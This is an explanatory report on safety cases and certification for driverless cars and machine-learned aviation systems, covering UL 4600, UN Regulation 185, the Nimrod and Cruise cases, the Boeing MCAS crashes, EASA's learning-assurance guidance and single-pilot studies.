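The best-known standard for safety cases in automated driving is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020. Koopman was its main author. The standard sets out what a safety case has to cover, without prescribing a technology, a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. Much of it is prompts about hazards and common mistakes, so that a team doesn't have to think of everything. Developers must address the mandatory prompts, and can skip many of the others only if they explain why. The standard also requires an independent assessment of the case. Following the standard is voluntary in the United States.

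*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Francesca Favarò and colleagues, describes Waymo's approach. Waymo's broad claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The company groups hazards by whether they come from the car's design, such as a failed sensor, from how the car drives even when everything works, or from running the service. Staff set acceptance criteria and review the evidence against them before approving a software release. They separately assess the credibility of the case itself by checking whether the evidence is good and whether the argument uses it properly.

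One of Waymo's criteria shows how a developer can replace a vague benchmark, such as "a careful human driver", with one it can measure. In 2022 its researchers built a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. They tested this model and Waymo's software in the same reconstructed fatal crashes, in the role of the driver responding to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and the software avoided 75%. The sample was small, so the gap is weak evidence that the software is better, and Waymo built both the model and the simulator. However, because the model is published, outsiders can dispute how it defines a careful driver.

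Waymo has published its method but not the completed safety case, so readers can judge whether the method is sensible but not how well Waymo applied it to a particular release.

### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted two sets of rules with much the same technical content, because its members belong to two different treaties.

| | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
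|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement | 1958 Agreement |
| Members include | United States, China, Canada | EU countries, Japan, South Korea |
| Legal effect | A template that each country may turn into law | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals |
| Who reviews the safety case | An assessor that the country designates | The national approval authority |
| Status in October 2026 | Established by the June vote | Not yet in force |

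Regulation No. 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The United Nations (2026) formally notified them of the draft on 30 July, which gave them six months to do so. UN News had reported in June that the rules would probably take effect in about a month, which was wrong for this regulation. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues vehicle regulations, gives the number of the parallel technical regulation as 26.

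A manufacturer starts with its safety management system, the procedures and responsibilities by which it finds and controls risks from design until the last car leaves service. Internal and independent auditors check this system periodically. The manufacturer then tests the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) explains that all three are necessary because regulators do not consider any one method sufficient.

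Test results go into the safety case. In the draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, manufacturers can show that their tests are broad enough by looking at the environments, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules covered, though none of these is enough alone. If the car has a collision during road testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the automated system contributed, the manufacturer must show how it has fixed the problem before it can get approval.

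The authority reviews the case and runs its own confirmatory tests. It can choose scenarios inside the car's operational design domain, at its edge or outside it, and run them virtually if the simulator is good enough. A test outside the domain might check whether a car designed for dry weather responds safely when it starts to snow.

After launch, the manufacturer must investigate safety-related events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to update its hazard analysis. Authorities must be able to read the car's data recorder through an electronic interface.

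The regulation may come into force before its guidance is finished. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the UN forum will consider the guidance in November and could adopt it in March 2027. The working group has already listed the safety-case requirements among the parts that need improvement. It expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

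According to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), approval of a driverless vehicle does not automatically allow it on public roads, and national governments still issue their own approvals for road use.

### Approval in Europe and self-certification in America

In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. The EU already applies this requirement to fully automated vehicles under its 2022 regulation. Approval authorities, or technical services working for them, assess the system. The UN procedure fits easily into this process.

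American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the manufacturer declares that its car meets them, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if the declaration turns out to be untrue or the car has a dangerous defect. The law requires these standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can tell for itself whether it complies, as it can with a rule that a car must stop within a given distance. A rule that a safety case must be convincing wouldn't be objective, because whether a case is convincing depends on who is reading it.

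The United States voted for the UN rules, but that didn't make them American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that a country that belongs to the 1998 Agreement is expected to start its own process for incorporating some or all of the text, and can give written notice if it decides it can't. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly" won't copy the UN text into its regulations.

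No federal safety rule specific to automated driving systems was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A car that has ordinary controls and meets existing standards can therefore operate without a driver even if its maker has not shown a federal regulator a safety case, although states can require permits. NHTSA has examined how 81 of its standards apply to unconventional designs such as automated vehicles, according to its *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025). In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and remove much of the variation between states' rules.

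China, which also belongs to the 1998 Agreement, has moved faster. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on 30 July 2026 and will apply it to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

The one real advantage of self-certification is that a company can't use official approval as a defense if its car is dangerous. But this only deters a company that expects someone to find the danger, and when accidents are rare, finding it may take many millions of miles of driving.

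### How few numbers there are

The UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria, as Japan's representative told the forum in March. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, supported adopting the rules but objected that nobody can currently measure the "competent and careful human driver". It also objected that the draft does not specify how much testing is "sufficient", which could leave a manufacturer testing for years without knowing whether it had finished.

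Vague criteria create a risk for the public too. Two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether it is adequate, and under Regulation No. 185 an approval in one country counts in others. A manufacturer with a weak case would therefore have a reason to take it to the most lenient authority.

Fixed numbers also have problems. No company can prove a death rate before launch, and if regulators published a list of 50 test scenarios, developers would make sure their cars passed those 50. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to commit to numbers in its own safety case, such as the 100 feet and the 1 in 1,000 above, and for the authority to challenge them. The UN guidance moves only slightly in this direction. One proposal removed advice on statistical methods for choosing the size of some user tests, but another encouraged manufacturers to explain, with calculations,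 how many people they had tested.

### Authors who look for support

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company seeking approval and set out to show that the system is safe, which makes it tempting to collect only favourable evidence. The most famous example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published the Nimrod Review in 2009.

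The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave called it a "lamentable job" and concluded that a careful one would have found the danger. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE didn't mention this at the meeting where the ministry accepted the work.

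The ministry also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which supported the safety case without having read BAE's reports. Independent assessment is therefore not enough by itself. An assessor also needs the time, expertise and authority to reject a safety case, and has to use them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to judge automated driving across every realistic situation. Many probably lack it today, but that is a reason to train better assessors.

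Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but shorter ones that operators write themselves, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would start by looking for danger. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, went further in 2011, arguing that asking engineers to prove a system safe invites confirmation bias and that they should try to show it is unsafe. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have since built some of this into the safety case itself. In their method, authors and reviewers record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and the claim stands only once someone has answered them. For the claim about pedestrians at night, one defeater would be "No wheelchair users took part in the tests".

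Developers can also look for evidence against a claim once the cars are in service. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold that, if crossed, shows a particular claim to be false. Suppose a developer claims that its cars recognise at least 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians in plain view from at least 100 feet away. If the fleet passes 10,000 such pedestrians a night, the claim allows about ten late recognitions. If engineers review one night's recordings and find 50, they know the claim is false, even if no one was hurt.

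This check is much faster than counting deaths, and it answers part of the objection that safety cases only confirm what their writers believe. But if engineers search the recordings only for people whom the car eventually recognised, they will miss anyone it never recognised.

Secrecy makes safety cases harder to check. A developer's rivals would want to read its safety case, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation is concerned about protecting confidential information. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) asked NHTSA to require independent review of safety cases, regular updates and public summaries that leave out business secrets. A summary that listed the main claims, the thresholds and the latest indicator results would reveal little about how the software works. It would also let outside groups, such as a school district or a cycling group, point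 out anything the developer had missed.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Indicators and reports can reveal a false claim only if the company passes on what it knows. At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran her over before stopping, and the Nissan's driver fled.

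The taxi's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was supposed to clear the lane after a side impact, so it tried to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, before its final stop. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Exponent found that the woman's feet and lower legs were in view of one of the car's cameras the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never identified or tracked them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. In a 2024 analysis, Koopman added that a careful driver would already have slowed for a pedestrian in the crossing ahead, even one in the next lane.

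Pulling over is normally the safe thing for a Level 4 car to do, but that assumption failed when a person was underneath a Cruise car. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, and estimated that without the change a similar crash might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. A fleet would have had only a 5% to 39% chance of encountering the problem in that distance, so a clean record would have been weak evidence that the problem was absent. Someone could have found it without any test driving by asking what the car does when a person is underneath it.

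The draft UN rules required the car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directed it otherwise. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that in many parts of America such help may take a long time to arrive. The objection is fair for a minor bump on a freeway, but it is much weaker when the car can't rule out that someone is trapped.

The dragging was an engineering failure, but Cruise then failed as an organisation that regulators relied on for evidence. By the next day, before the company met federal, state and city officials, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. They planned to play the full video without explaining it. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that poor internet connections had probably kept officials in some of the meetings from seeing the video clearly, and that nobody from Cruise told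 them what it showed. Cruise told journalists that its car had braked aggressively to minimise the impact, but left the dragging out of that statement and its first written crash reports to NHTSA.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the second movement from another government agency. The department asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise denied withholding the video, but stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November.

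Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false written report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, on top of a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

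An independent assessor reading Cruise's safety case that September could not have known how the company would report a crash in October. The UN rules try to address this problem by requiring audits of the safety management system and a recorder whose data authorities can retrieve in a standard format. With that access, the California DMV could have checked the recorder's data for the car's second movement instead of learning of it from another agency.

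## Aviation's failure targets and machine learning

For decades, aircraft manufacturers have had to justify their designs to a regulator before launch, and their arguments are more quantitative than those for cars. The best-known number is the 10⁻⁹ target, roughly the highest probability per flight hour that regulators accept for a failure that would destroy an airliner. Engineers calculate this probability because it is too low to test. The calculation relies on software that reviewers can trace back to written requirements and on pilots who can step in when something breaks. If machine-learned software flew an aircraft without a pilot, reviewers could not trace the software in this way and no pilot could step in.

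### Ranking failures by their effects

Engineers start by listing failure conditions, which describe what happens to the aircraft and not what caused it. Losing every cockpit display is one failure condition, whichever part broke. Conditions with worse effects must be rarer.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
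| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths or serious injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The European rule, CS 25.1309, also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on one highly reliable part and must ensure that losing the aircraft would take at least two failures.

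Suppose either of two computers can control the aircraft, and each fails once every 100,000 hours. On a ten-hour flight each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is

(10⁻⁴)² = 10⁻⁸ per flight, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

which only just meets the target. Hidden failures can ruin this result. If the second computer is a silent backup that mechanics check every 1,000 hours, there is on average a 0.5% chance that it is already broken when the first one fails. The aircraft would then lose both computers at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the limit.

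The official guidance on the rule, AMC 25.1309, explains where the target comes from. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally:

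10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

Because the target applies to each failure condition separately, it is not an accident rate. If an airliner type has 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, one failure condition at the limit would cause a crash about every 67 years, and 100 of them would cause three crashes every two years. That total leaves out pilot error, weather and the other causes behind most historical accidents. Airliners crash far less often than this, so most failure conditions must be well below the limit.

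The guess that an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions matters more when there are no pilots. Systems would have to make many of the judgements that pilots make today, and each dangerous mistake they could make would be a new failure condition. If there were 1,000 catastrophic conditions instead of 100, the aircraft could meet the target for each one and still have ten times the total risk.

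### Why software has a level instead of a probability

The calculation works for hardware because parts break more or less at random, and manufacturers can measure how often. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in a program is there from the first flight and causes a failure whenever the aircraft meets the conditions that trigger it. Two computers running the same program would fail together, so adding a second one doesn't protect against the mistake.

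For this reason, as EASA explains in its 2024 concept paper, safety assessors include the computer hardware and its input data in their failure-rate calculations but leave out the software. They control programming mistakes by requiring more rigorous development where a failure would do more harm. The required degree of rigour is called the assurance level. DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, sets 26 objectives at Level D, 62 at Level C, 69 at Level B and 71 at Level A. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must also do more of the checking.

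Stricter levels require more thorough testing. For example, code might let the engines' thrust reversers open only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. At Level C, testers must run every line at least once. At Level B, they must also test both outcomes of the decision. At Level A, they must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

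Coding errors have very rarely caused airliner crashes, but the method mainly checks that a program meets its requirements, so a correctly coded program can still carry out a dangerous requirement.

### The pilot as a safeguard

Pilots affect the calculation mainly through the severity ranking. The guidance lets a manufacturer count on the crew to correct a failure if the crew has the information it needs and the task doesn't demand exceptional skill or strength. Once the manufacturer has shown that the task is reasonable, its analysis can assume that the pilots always perform it correctly. A fault that would crash an aircraft with no pilot can therefore be ranked as major rather than catastrophic.

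Small changes in that assumption have large effects. A design with a fault that occurs once every 100,000 hours, the limit for a major condition, is acceptable if pilots always correct the fault. But if they fail one time in 1,000, the fault destroys an aircraft once every 100 million hours, ten times the rate allowed for a catastrophic condition.

Boeing relied on this kind of credit for the 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

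In 2019, the NTSB reviewed Boeing's safety assessment and found that Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", because the company expected pilots to recognise the problem and counter it. With that rating, the ban on single failures did not apply.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air MAX repeatedly triggered MCAS. The captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, and the crash killed 157 people.

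Boeing had tested its assumption in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the movement of the tail surface that MCAS controls, not the sensor fault that would cause that movement. The test pilots therefore didn't face a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude at the same time, as the real crews did. A committee of the US House of Representatives later reported that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and had found the result catastrophic. The guidance assumed a response within about four seconds. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the Lion Air pilots' manual.

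The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew coped with the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moves the tail surface and landed safely. One success among these three crews is far too little data to establish a rate, but if pilots really failed two times in three, a fault occurring at the maximum rate allowed for a major condition would destroy aircraft about 6,700 times as often as the catastrophic target permits.

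Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. The original software did what its requirements specified, so more careful coding wouldn't have prevented either crash.

The MAX crashes are evidence against trusting either automation or the ability of pilots to correct its failures. A manufacturer that removed the pilots couldn't repeat Boeing's mistake of counting on them in its safety assessment, but it would have to re-rate every fault that counts as major today because a pilot can correct it. Some of those faults would become catastrophic unless another system could do the pilot's part.

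### Software that nobody wrote line by line

Some of those systems would have to perform tasks that engineers can't write as rules, such as recognising a runway. In conventional aircraft software, engineers divide each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for each one. Reviewers can then trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which helps them find code that meets no requirement.

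A neural network learns from examples instead. Developers show it thousands of labelled images, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. A network may have millions of weights, and none corresponds to a particular requirement. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA warns that breaking down requirements may never fully describe behaviour learned this way.

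The usual coverage tests also stop being useful for neural networks. A network does nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single photograph can run almost every line of its code. Testing could therefore reach 100% coverage without revealing that the network mistakes motorways for runways.

EASA's approach, learning assurance, shifts much of the checking from the code to the data and training. Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the learning process, making a W.

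### Learning assurance step by step

Developers begin by defining the conditions in which the system must work. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the learned part, which can differ. For example, a landing aid might have to work in visibility down to 5 kilometres, while its neural network handles only visibility of 8 kilometres or more, with something else covering the rest. Developers occasionally give the network a wider range than the system needs, because that improves its performance near the edges. EASA leaves much of the method to developers, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out processes and tools for specifying both domains.

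The next step is to collect data that covers those conditions. One method is to divide the domain into boxes and count the examples in each. Five bands of visibility, six positions of the sun, ten distances, three runway surfaces and five wind angles make 4,500 boxes. At 100 images per box, the developer would need 450,000 images.

EASA expects developers to evaluate the model across every pair of conditions, of which there are only 323 here. This is much more practical than testing every combination, but a network could do well on every pair and still fail when a low sun, a wet surface and a long distance occur together. No one can list every background that might appear behind a runway, either. EASA accepts that judging whether a data set is complete takes a lot of expert work, whatever tools the developer uses.

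Developers then divide the data into three sets. They train the network on one, compare versions of it on another, and keep the third, the test set, for the final check. If the network does badly on the test set and they improve it, they may need a new test set, just as a tuned simulator needs fresh track results. Developers must also keep records of the training and show that they can reproduce the result. EASA doesn't currently accept systems that keep learning in service.

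The most mathematical requirement concerns generalisation, meaning how well the network performs on data it has never seen. The generalisation gap is the difference between its error rate in development and its error rate in service. One limit on the gap that EASA quotes, from statistical learning theory, is

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ N]

Here N is the number of training images, d measures how flexible the type of network is, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit doesn't hold. For a network with d of 1 million, 10 million training images and δ of one in a million, the limit is 0.55. The network's error rate could therefore be up to 55 percentage points higher in service than in training, so the limit is almost useless to a regulator. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that these limits are often too loose for neural networks.

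Developers can get a much tighter limit from images that the network didn't train on, because the flexibility of the network then no longer matters. A standard version for the gap between the error rate in testing and in service is

gap < √[ln(1/δ) ÷ 2N]

where N is now the number of test images. About 69,000 images would bring this limit down to one percentage point. The formula assumes, however, that each image is an independent sample of what the aircraft will meet.

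Developers also test stability and robustness. Slight changes to the input, such as camera noise, shouldn't change the network's answer much. The network must also cope with fog and snow if they are within its domain, and developers should also test it on images from outside the domain and images altered to fool it. So far, mathematical proofs can show that no small change to one particular photograph will fool the network, but not that this holds for every photograph the camera might take.

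Finally, the trained network has to run on the aircraft's computer. Engineers often shrink it to fit, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits, and must then confirm that it still behaves as it did in testing. Graphics processors, common in machine learning, need new guidance because existing rules for aircraft hardware don't cover some of their features. Once the system is in service, the manufacturer has to record data and check that its assumptions about operating conditions still hold.

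When a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA also wants a cautious estimate of how often the network will fail, based on its measured performance. Machine-learned software therefore gets a failure probability, unlike conventional software, although EASA admits that relating the two kinds of probability is difficult.

### A camera that looks for the runway

EASA's concept paper includes a landing aid from the company Daedalean. A neural network finds the runway in images from a forward-facing camera on a small aircraft. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position and shows the pilot whether it is on the right path. The system is for hard runways in daylight and good visibility, and the pilot makes every decision. The paper also mentions that the system could be connected to an autopilot, which would make errors more dangerous. The numbers below are invented to show how the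 calculation could go wrong.

Suppose the network misplaces the runway in 1 of every 1,000 images. The camera takes ten images a second and the final approach lasts three minutes, so each approach has 1,800 images, of which 1.8 are wrong on average. One wrong image does little harm, because the software can ignore a runway that seems to jump sideways for a tenth of a second. Suppose it takes ten wrong images in a row to mislead the autopilot. If the errors were independent, the chance of that would be about

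1,800 × (1/1,000)¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁷ per approach

which would easily meet any aviation target.

But two images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. If glare from a wet runway fools the network once, it will probably keep fooling it until the aircraft has moved or the light has changed. Suppose the errors come in runs of five seconds, or 50 images. The network is still wrong in 1 of every 1,000 images, but now there are

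1.8 ÷ 50 = 0.036 runs per approach

so the autopilot would follow false guidance for five seconds on about one approach in 28. The two answers differ by a factor of more than 10²⁵, and the error rate per image is the same in both.

An average error rate can also hide conditions in which the network performs much worse. If all the errors happen in low sun, and 2% of approaches are in low sun, about five out of six of those approaches would include at least one false run. EASA cautions that these error rates are averages and advises developers to look for the parts of the domain where errors are concentrated.

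The same problem makes a test set less informative than its size suggests. If each approach produces 1,800 images, the 69,000 images that seemed enough earlier could come from only 38 landings. Even 1,000 separate approaches without a false run would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above about 3 in 1,000 approaches. Developers would learn more from a few images of each of many airports, in different weather and light, than from millions of images of the same few landings.

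Adding a second camera and a second network might not help much, since the same glare could fool both. EASA tells developers to check that the errors of supposedly independent parts are uncorrelated. Satellite positioning would be a better check because glare doesn't affect it. If it caught all but 1 in 1,000 of the false runs, about 4 approaches in 100,000 would still have an undetected one. With one landing per flight hour, that would be too frequent even for a major failure condition.

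A pilot looking out of the window is another check, but glare that causes the camera to make errors may dazzle the pilot too. A manufacturer that multiplied the two error rates would be wrongly assuming that the errors are independent, as it would if it treated successive images as independent.

### What EASA accepts so far

In Issue 2 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, EASA said it would at first accept machine-learned components only if none of their parts needed Level A or B. Its reasons were that industry had little operating experience with the new guidance, and that methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at those levels didn't exist yet. For unsupervised learning, in which a system looks for patterns in unlabelled data, it set the limit at Level D.

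Engineers can sometimes build a critical function from independent parts with lower assurance levels, because several parts would have to fail together for the function to fail. EASA doesn't allow this inside a machine-learned component, so a developer can't divide a Level B task between two Level C neural networks.

For now, a learned component can't do a job in which its failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. A conventional system could perhaps monitor it and keep its mistakes from having such serious effects. Ordinary software can detect when an aircraft is flying too slowly, but checking whether a network has correctly recognised an unfamiliar runway may require another network.

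Issue 2 is guidance, and the November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, is the first step towards turning it into rules for Levels 1 and 2. EASA wrote the proposal in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The consultation lasted three months, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA's September 2026 list of recent work doesn't include the second proposal due that year. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show this phase running until 2027.

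EASA also expects industry standards to supply some of the detailed methods. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, were still writing their joint standard for machine learning when Issue 2 came out.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA released in June 2026, covers more than the regulatory proposal. According to EASA's announcement, it covers Level 3 as well as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes two ideas that could make approval easier. The essay doesn't mention whether machine learning is still excluded from Levels A and B, which would matter more for replacing pilots than either idea.

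Traditional certification considers what happens when a system fails, but not how many accidents it prevents when it works. Under the draft, as the essay describes it, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could get credit for this "net safety benefit" and qualify for an assurance level one step lower. An EASA board would decide each case. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and no system could go below a set minimum level.

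The case for this is similar to RAND's argument about driverless cars. If a warning system would prevent ten crashes for every one it caused, and strict certification made it too expensive to install, the strict rules would lead to more deaths. But the manufacturer would have to estimate how many rare accidents its system will prevent, and it has a reason to be optimistic. If the estimate is too high, the system protects the aircraft less than expected and has also been developed less rigorously. A change of one level can make a large difference, since going from Level C to Level D under DO-178C removes 36 of 62 objectives.

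The other idea is to give credit for service experience, including what the essay calls "shadow operations", in which the new system runs in the background on real flights. Nobody acts on its output, but engineers compare it with what happened. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would collect 300,000 hours in a year. If there were no failures, that would be enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for a major condition. The same fleet would need a century without failures to rule out a rate above the limit for a hazardous condition.

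A shadow system's mistakes also don't affect the images it receives next. If the landing camera misplaces the runway by 20 metres while running in the background, the pilot stays on the correct path and the next image shows the runway in its usual position. If the same camera were steering, the aircraft would drift off course, and the network would then receive images from angles that may have been rare in its training data.

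## What happened when EASA tested the case for one pilot fewer

As a smaller first step than an empty cockpit, aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept. Single-pilot operations, with one pilot for the whole flight, might follow. EASA commissioned a group led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, with its German counterpart DLR, to find out whether either could be as safe as flying with two pilots. The group's final reports came out in June 2025.

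### One pilot awake

European rules require two pilots at the controls of every passenger jet, according to EASA's outline of the rules it hopes to write for eMCO. On very long flights, airlines therefore carry a third or fourth pilot so that two can fly while the others rest. Under eMCO, two pilots could cover a long flight by taking turns at the controls.

Pilots already fly alone for short periods, because current guidance lets a tired colleague nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes and then take 20 minutes to wake up properly before taking control. An eMCO segment would last up to 150 minutes. Manufacturers argue that today's automation can already support one pilot for long stretches of cruise, and that new systems would handle what it can't, for example by detecting that the pilot had collapsed and keeping the aircraft stable until the other pilot arrived.

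In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) worked through 25 situations, including a fuel leak, a thunderstorm ahead and a bomb threat. For each one, they compared how two pilots handle it today with what would happen if one of them were asleep, and looked for something that could compensate for that pilot's absence.

Sudden loss of cabin pressure is one of the hardest cases. At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. In that time, a sleeping pilot has to wake up, understand what is happening and put on an oxygen mask, which a pilot at the controls can reach for straight away. The researchers assumed that an eMCO aircraft would start its emergency descent automatically, but they could not say whether 15 seconds would be enough for the sleeping pilot.

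Toilet breaks are a more ordinary problem. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours, on average, between toilet visits, but a pilot flying alone for two and a half hours can't leave the seat. If the need became urgent, the pilot on duty would be unavailable to fly while the other was still groggy from sleep.

### Noticing that a pilot is ill or asleep

Doctors' limits on airline pilots' health rest partly on a calculation called the 1% rule. A pilot with a 1% chance of sudden incapacitation in a year has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of it in any given hour. About a tenth of flying time is close enough to the ground for this to be immediately dangerous, and the rule assumes that the other pilot fails to save the aircraft in one such case out of 100:

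10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The result matches aviation's target for catastrophic failures, and the second pilot accounts for a factor of 100 in it. Under eMCO, both pilots would still be at the controls for take-off and landing, when the aircraft needs that protection most. At cruising altitude there is more time to recover, provided a person or system detects the problem.

In a 1971 simulator study that Zon and Roelen cite, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Zon and Roelen want a monitoring system to match that time. Cameras can track how far a pilot's eyelids have closed, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere with this, and no single instrument detects every form of incapacitation. A co-pilot can spot sweating or an illogical input, and then ask what's wrong. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes,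 but the average delay would be seven and a half minutes if they noticed the problem at the next visit, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

Milder problems seem to be far more common than sudden collapse. The project surveyed 6,300 pilots, of whom 4,161 answered questions about incapacitation or impairment. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) calculates from their answers that a pilot notices subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would affect about one eMCO segment in 200. The figure is rough because the survey didn't define subtle incapacitation and many respondents probably counted tiredness, but a pilot alone at night is more likely to suffer from tiredness than from any other impairment.

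Cross-checking is even harder to replace. Two pilots check each other's settings, calculations and decisions throughout a flight. Software can make these checks for predictable tasks, such as comparing a chosen altitude with a clearance, but Zon and Roelen conclude that current technology can't do so for every task and decision. A lone pilot would have to check their own work, and someone who has misread a weather report may well make the same mistake when checking it.

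### Five crews and nine crews

The project also ran two simulator experiments.

| | Airbus A320 | Airbus A350 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 crews (10 pilots) | 9 crews (18 pilots) |
| Main subject | Fatigue, boredom and waking up | Workload, awareness and decisions |
| Resting pilot | Slept in the cockpit seat | Waited awake in another room |
| Events | A closed airport, then an engine fire | A sick passenger; in a second flight, two hydraulic failures |
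| Same events with two pilots on duty throughout | Not tested | Not tested |

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) describe the A320 experiment in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*. They wanted ten crews but found five in ten months of recruiting. Participation was unpaid and began at three in the morning, and eMCO is a sensitive subject among pilots.

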